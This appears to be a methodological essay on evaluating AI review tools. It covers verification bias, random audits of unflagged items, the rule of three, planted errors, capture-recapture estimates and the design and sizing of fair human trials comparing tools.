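Finding security flaws faster helps users only if someone has time to fix them. If an AI tool reports 1,000 real flaws and the software's maintainers have time to fix only 40, a metric of problems found per reviewer-hour counts all 1,000 as successes, even though the 960 unfixed flaws still put users at risk.

More reports can lead to fewer fixes, because the same people check the reports and fix the flaws. Suppose a project's maintainers have 100 hours a month, and need one hour to check a report and four to fix the flaw. With 20 valid reports, they can check and fix all 20. With 60, checking every report takes 60 hours and leaves time for only ten fixes. They could still fix 20 a month by leaving 40 reports unchecked, but one of those might describe the most dangerous flaw. A reliable severity rating would help them choose which to check.

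Including a tested patch with each report would help more. If the maintainers needed only an hour to review and release each patch, they could deal with 50 of the 60 flaws. In Meta's trial, people felt obliged to check an AI's patch as well as the comment that prompted it, so the calculation has to include the hour of review. But when hundreds of flaws already await repair, using extra AI effort to write and test patches will usually do more good than using it to find hundreds more flaws.

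## Estimating what was missed and comparing tools fairly

To calculate recall, a team has to know how many real problems there were, including the ones nobody found. The example of 1,000 items has 20 problems by design, but in real work people know only about the items they have checked. If they check only flagged items, they can't know the tool's recall.

### Verification bias

Tool B flags 34 items, 14 of which have real problems. A team that checks all 34 learns that the tool's precision is 41%. Its recall depends on how many problems are among the 966 unflagged items. Recall is 100% if there are none, 70% if there are six, and below 15% if there are 80.

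*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no analysis of the flagged items can narrow this range. Two sets of work can have identical flagged items even if every unflagged item is sound in the first set and faulty in the second. A team that checks only flagged items can't tell the two sets apart, so any limit on misses that holds for the second set is useless for the first.

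Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
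| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Dividing the cases found in each group by the share biopsied gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%.

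This correction assumes that the 40 people with normal scans who had biopsies were typical of all 400. If doctors chose them because they had symptoms, 57% is too low. The newer methods that Arifin and Yusof (2025) propose in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* rely on a similar assumption.

The correction also depends on a few cases. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cases, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the women examined would have cut that to 70%.

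### Random audits and the rule of three

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged items. If 966 items hide six problems, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is:

(866/966) × (865/965) × … × (861/961) ≈ 0.52

So about half the time, the audit finds nothing. At three minutes an item, it also takes 300 minutes, which was the team's whole budget in the earlier comparison of tools A and B.

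A clean audit still provides a limit. If a share q of the unflagged items have problems, the chance that k random checks are all clean is (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^k = 0.05, so q ≈ ln(20) / k ≈ 3 / k

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table uses the exact version.

| Clean checks | Upper limit on the share with problems | Time at 3 minutes each |
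|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 3 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 598 | 0.5% | 30 hours |

A low limit on this share can still allow poor recall. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relationship:

share of unreviewed items with problems = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

Tool B misses 30% of the problems, yet only 0.6% of its unflagged items are problems (0.02 × 0.3 / 0.966), which makes the tool look excellent. Even if a check of 100 unflagged items finds no problems, as many as 27 could remain among the rest, so tool B's recall could be as low as 14 / 41, or 34%.

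Ruling out six or more misses takes about 380 clean checks, or 19 hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing the items more cleverly can't help much unless the team assumes something about where the misses are. Any valid audit that always passes a clean set of 966 items needs at least 153 checks on average to rule out six misses. In general, the number of checks grows with the number of unflagged items divided by the number of misses to rule out.

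Audits are more worthwhile for larger collections. In an example from the same paper, a tool flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Auditors check 300 unflagged sentences and find nothing relevant, then check 500 flagged ones and find 100 relevant. With 95% confidence, the tool's recall is at least 85%. If one of the 300 unflagged sentences had been relevant, that lower limit would have been about 79%.

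A small team can spread an audit over time. Ten checks a week take half an hour and add up to 520 in a year. If all 520 were clean, the upper limit would be about 0.6%, provided neither the tool nor the work had changed. A team that uses the results to improve the tool needs a new sample to test the improved version.

Lijo applies the rule of three to the decision to stop checking AI drafts. In the earlier example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts have a defect. Showing that a model has reached that level requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no defects.

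### Sampling the riskier items more often

If the tool gives every item a risk score, auditors can check high-scoring unflagged items more often and then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 166 of the 966 unflagged items have higher scores and contain five of the six problems, while the other 800 contain one. By checking 50 items from each group, auditors would find 1.6 problems on average, compared with 0.6 in a simple random sample of 100. Each problem found in the higher-scoring group counts as 166 / 50, or 3.3 problems, and each one found in the lower-scoring group counts as 800 / 50, or 16. The estimate is about as precise as one from 180 simple random checks.

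Auditors can concentrate too heavily on the riskier group. If they checked 90 items from that group and ten from the safer one, they would find 2.7 problems on average, but the estimate would be less precise than with simple random sampling because each problem found among the ten would count as 80.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. The chance of sampling a post depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, using the scores made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as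 it was with unchanged scores.

Auditors' own mistakes also distort the estimates. If auditors recognise only 70% of the problems they look at, as radiologists did in Evans's clinic, the limit after 100 clean checks rises from 3% to about 4.3%. False alarms can cause larger errors. If auditors checked all 966 items and wrongly reported 1% of the sound ones, they would report about ten false problems along with the six real ones, and Tool B's recall would appear to be 47% instead of 70%. Getting a second opinion on those 16 reports takes little time and removes most of the error.

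Pinterest saves human time by having an AI model label the sampled posts while people check a random subset. Dobi and colleagues watch the model's false positive rate especially closely. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model mislabels 0.1% of the rest as violating, about half of the violations it flags are false.

### Planted errors

Planting errors gives evaluators a known number of problems to find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested the checks on AI-written scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. Automatic tests and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. The harmless changes were essential for comparing eight models as the reviewer, because the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them but wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes. The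 researchers also checked whether each rejection named the planted defect, since a reviewer can reject faulty code for the wrong reason.

The main weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT checked that each was hard for an existing AI critic, which controls the difficulty but doesn't make the bugs typical. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that repeated another company's figure, but 44–67% of other kinds. The overall catch rate therefore depended on the mix of errors Lijo chose. Lijo planned a check against natural errors, but the AI had made none in 140 briefs.

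### Waiting for outcomes

A missed problem may come to light later, as interval cancers do when they are diagnosed between screenings. Waiting for such failures takes no reviewer time, although someone has to trace each one back to the item that caused it. The results may also arrive years later, after the team has replaced the tool.

Some misses are never discovered, so recall estimated from later outcomes can be too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. If a small clot had cleared up by itself, the scan that missed it would have counted as a correct negative. Similarly, a security hole that nobody has exploited may not appear in any incident record.

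### Pooling several people's finds

An evaluator can have several reviewers or tools check the same items and combine everything they find. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) did this for defects in the design of a user interface. Human inspectors had found 72 defects. ChatGPT and Gemini together found 33 of those and another 55 that no inspector had found. The AI tools' combined recall was 46% measured against the inspectors' list, but about 70% against the pooled list. An evaluator who treated the inspectors' list as complete would also have counted the 55 new defects as false flags.

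*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many problems are on neither. Ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems and another, working separately, finds ten, with eight on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If they found two-thirds of all the problems, there must be 15:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

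The two lists contain 14 different problems, so about one remains to be found. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 13 × 11 / 9 − 1, or 14.9, and still works when the lists don't overlap.

Capture-recapture assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a problem the first reviewer found than one the first missed. Usually the second reviewer is more likely to find it, because some problems are easier for everyone to find. If the work also contained five problems that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total would be 20, but the estimate would remain 15. Two tools built on similar AI models are likely to miss the same problems, so the method would make both look more thorough than they are.

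The formula can also overestimate the total. For the interface defects, it gives 72 × 88 / 33, or 192. This may be too high because people and AI tools seem to notice different kinds of defects, which reduces the overlap.

Incorrect finds and poor matching cause further errors. If the second reviewer also reported five false problems, the estimate would rise from 15 to 22.5. If instead the evaluator failed to recognise two of the eight matches, it would rise from 15 to 20. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues first applied capture-recapture to software inspections, in 13 review sessions where nobody knew the true number of defects. Their study therefore could not show how accurate the estimates were. The method needs at least two complete, independent reviews, so it suits a small sample better than a whole queue.

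### When experts disagree about what counts

The reference answers can be wrong. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six AI models to review short programs, explain any fault and suggest a repair. The models appeared to reject 16.0% of the correct programs. Farrag then checked the disputed programs against their written requirements and found that many had real defects. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 5.9%, or 8.7% if programs that failed only at the limits of their number format still counted as correct.

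Farrag reports results under both sets of labels and treats the original set as the main one, because the search for defects had focused on programs the models rejected. This is another case of verification bias, since correcting labels only where a tool disagreed with them tends to favour the tool.

Experts should first judge each case separately, without knowing whether a tool flagged it, and have the option to answer "cannot determine". The evaluator can then show how the score depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose three experts judge tool B's 34 flags:

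| A flag counts as correct if | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts agree that it is | 10 | 29% |
| At least two do | 14 | 41% |
| At least one does | 19 | 56% |

If tool B beats its rival under all three rules, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the ranking depends on the rule, the organisation has to decide what it wants reviewers to catch before it can choose a tool. The same experts should use the same rules to judge problems the tools missed, or recall and precision will be based on different definitions.

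### A fair comparison

A fair trial of tools A and B could work as follows:

1. Draw batches of items from real work, at the usual base rate (to keep the low-prevalence effect realistic), and use the same batches in every arm.
2. Set up four arms: tool A, tool B, reviewers who have no tool and choose for themselves where to look, and reviewers who check items in random order. The last two arms show whether a tool beats human judgement and whether it beats chance.
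3. Give every arm the same total reviewer time for each batch, for example 300 minutes. If a tool requires a second reader or a meeting, that time comes out of the 300 minutes.
4. Assign reviewers to arms at random, let them practise, and make sure nobody sees the same batch twice.
5. Record when each person opens, reports or dismisses an item. Continue recording until someone has repaired or rejected every reported problem, and include the time of authors and arbitrators.
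6. Have independent experts judge all the findings without knowing which arm produced them. Rewrite the findings in one format first, because the style of an AI comment can give it away. Mix in a random sample of items that nobody reported.
7. Report the problems caught after, say, 100, 200 and 300 minutes, with serious ones counted separately. People pace themselves, so a team that will really have only 100 minutes should run separate sessions of that length.

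*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) used a similar blind audit for clinical AI, hiding which of four arms each case came from and shuffling the order of cases separately for each annotator.

Using the same batches in every arm saves much auditing. If reviewers find 239 problems with tool A and 294 with tool B, recall is 23% higher with tool B, however many problems there were in total. The experts have to judge only the reported problems to make this comparison, but they need the random sample of unreported items to estimate the recall itself.

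An easier design lets reviewers take as long as they like and measures both time and accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this for legal paperwork and found that an AI assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced review time. The result is clear when both improve, but if people had been more accurate and slower, the study could not have shown whether the tool or the extra time was responsible.

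Assigning each reviewer to a single arm also matters because people change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. Some trials show or hide the tool's advice at random for each decision. This biases the result if reviewers gradually come to trust or ignore the tool, because they see its advice less often than they would in normal use.

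Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. If the tool improves accuracy by ten points at first but only four after months of use, this design can separate the initial benefit from the six-point decline. It can also show whether people work less well once they lose the tool. However, the main comparison is less precise because fewer reviewers contribute to it.

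### How large the trial has to be

With 300 minutes and unranked flags, the expected combined recall was 57% with tool A and 70% with tool B. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

problems per arm = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls, and the answer is about 211 problems. At a base rate of 2%, collecting that many problems takes more than 10,500 items, or 11 batches of 1,000.

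The formula treats each problem as independent evidence, but one careful reviewer may catch most of the problems in a batch. If 5% of the variation in catches comes from differences between reviewers, and each reviewer handles one batch with 20 problems, the number of problems needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each arm then needs about 21 reviewers and 105 hours, so the four arms take 420 hours before repairs and auditing. With ten or fewer reviewers per arm, no number of items would be enough. Detecting a difference of five points, such as 65% against 70%, would take about 6.5 times as many problems.

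Measuring changes in working time is no easier. Lijo calculates that METR's study, with 246 tasks and 16 developers, could reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers.

The analysis has to allow for chance differences between reviewers and between items. One method is to recalculate the result many times, each time with a new random sample of the trial's reviewers and batches. In Lijo's simulation with 16 workers, a method that resampled only tasks gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value 88% of the time. Leaving out one worker at a time gave intervals that contained it 95% of the time.

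Too few items can also create a false finding. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared four ways of running AI code review on the same eight cases. An apparent improvement in catching planted defects lost statistical significance once Kwon accounted for correlation between findings from the same case. After Kwon also corrected for multiple comparisons, the smallest p-value was 0.25.

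### Cheaper designs

Replaying old cases shows what a tool would have flagged and, where the outcomes are known, how many problems it would have missed. It can't show how people would have responded, which matters because London's arbitrators rejected many of the AI's correct flags. Old records may also be complete only for items that somebody examined, which brings back verification bias. The cases may also be in a current AI model's training data. Lijo avoided this by using company filings published after the models' training data was collected.

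Simulated reviewers are useful for testing a trial's instructions, time log and scoring before people take part. In Lijo's experiment, 540 AI sessions cost the equivalent of less than $10 and exposed a fault that made lookups fail for three company names. Simulations can't measure how long people take to dismiss a flag, when they tire or how their trust changes, unless the evaluator has already measured those things in people and built them into the simulation.

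Both designs can make the human trial smaller. If a replay shows that tool A misses many more serious problems than tool B at every workable setting, the evaluator can drop tool A from the trial and save 105 reviewer-hours, though the remaining three arms still need human reviewers.
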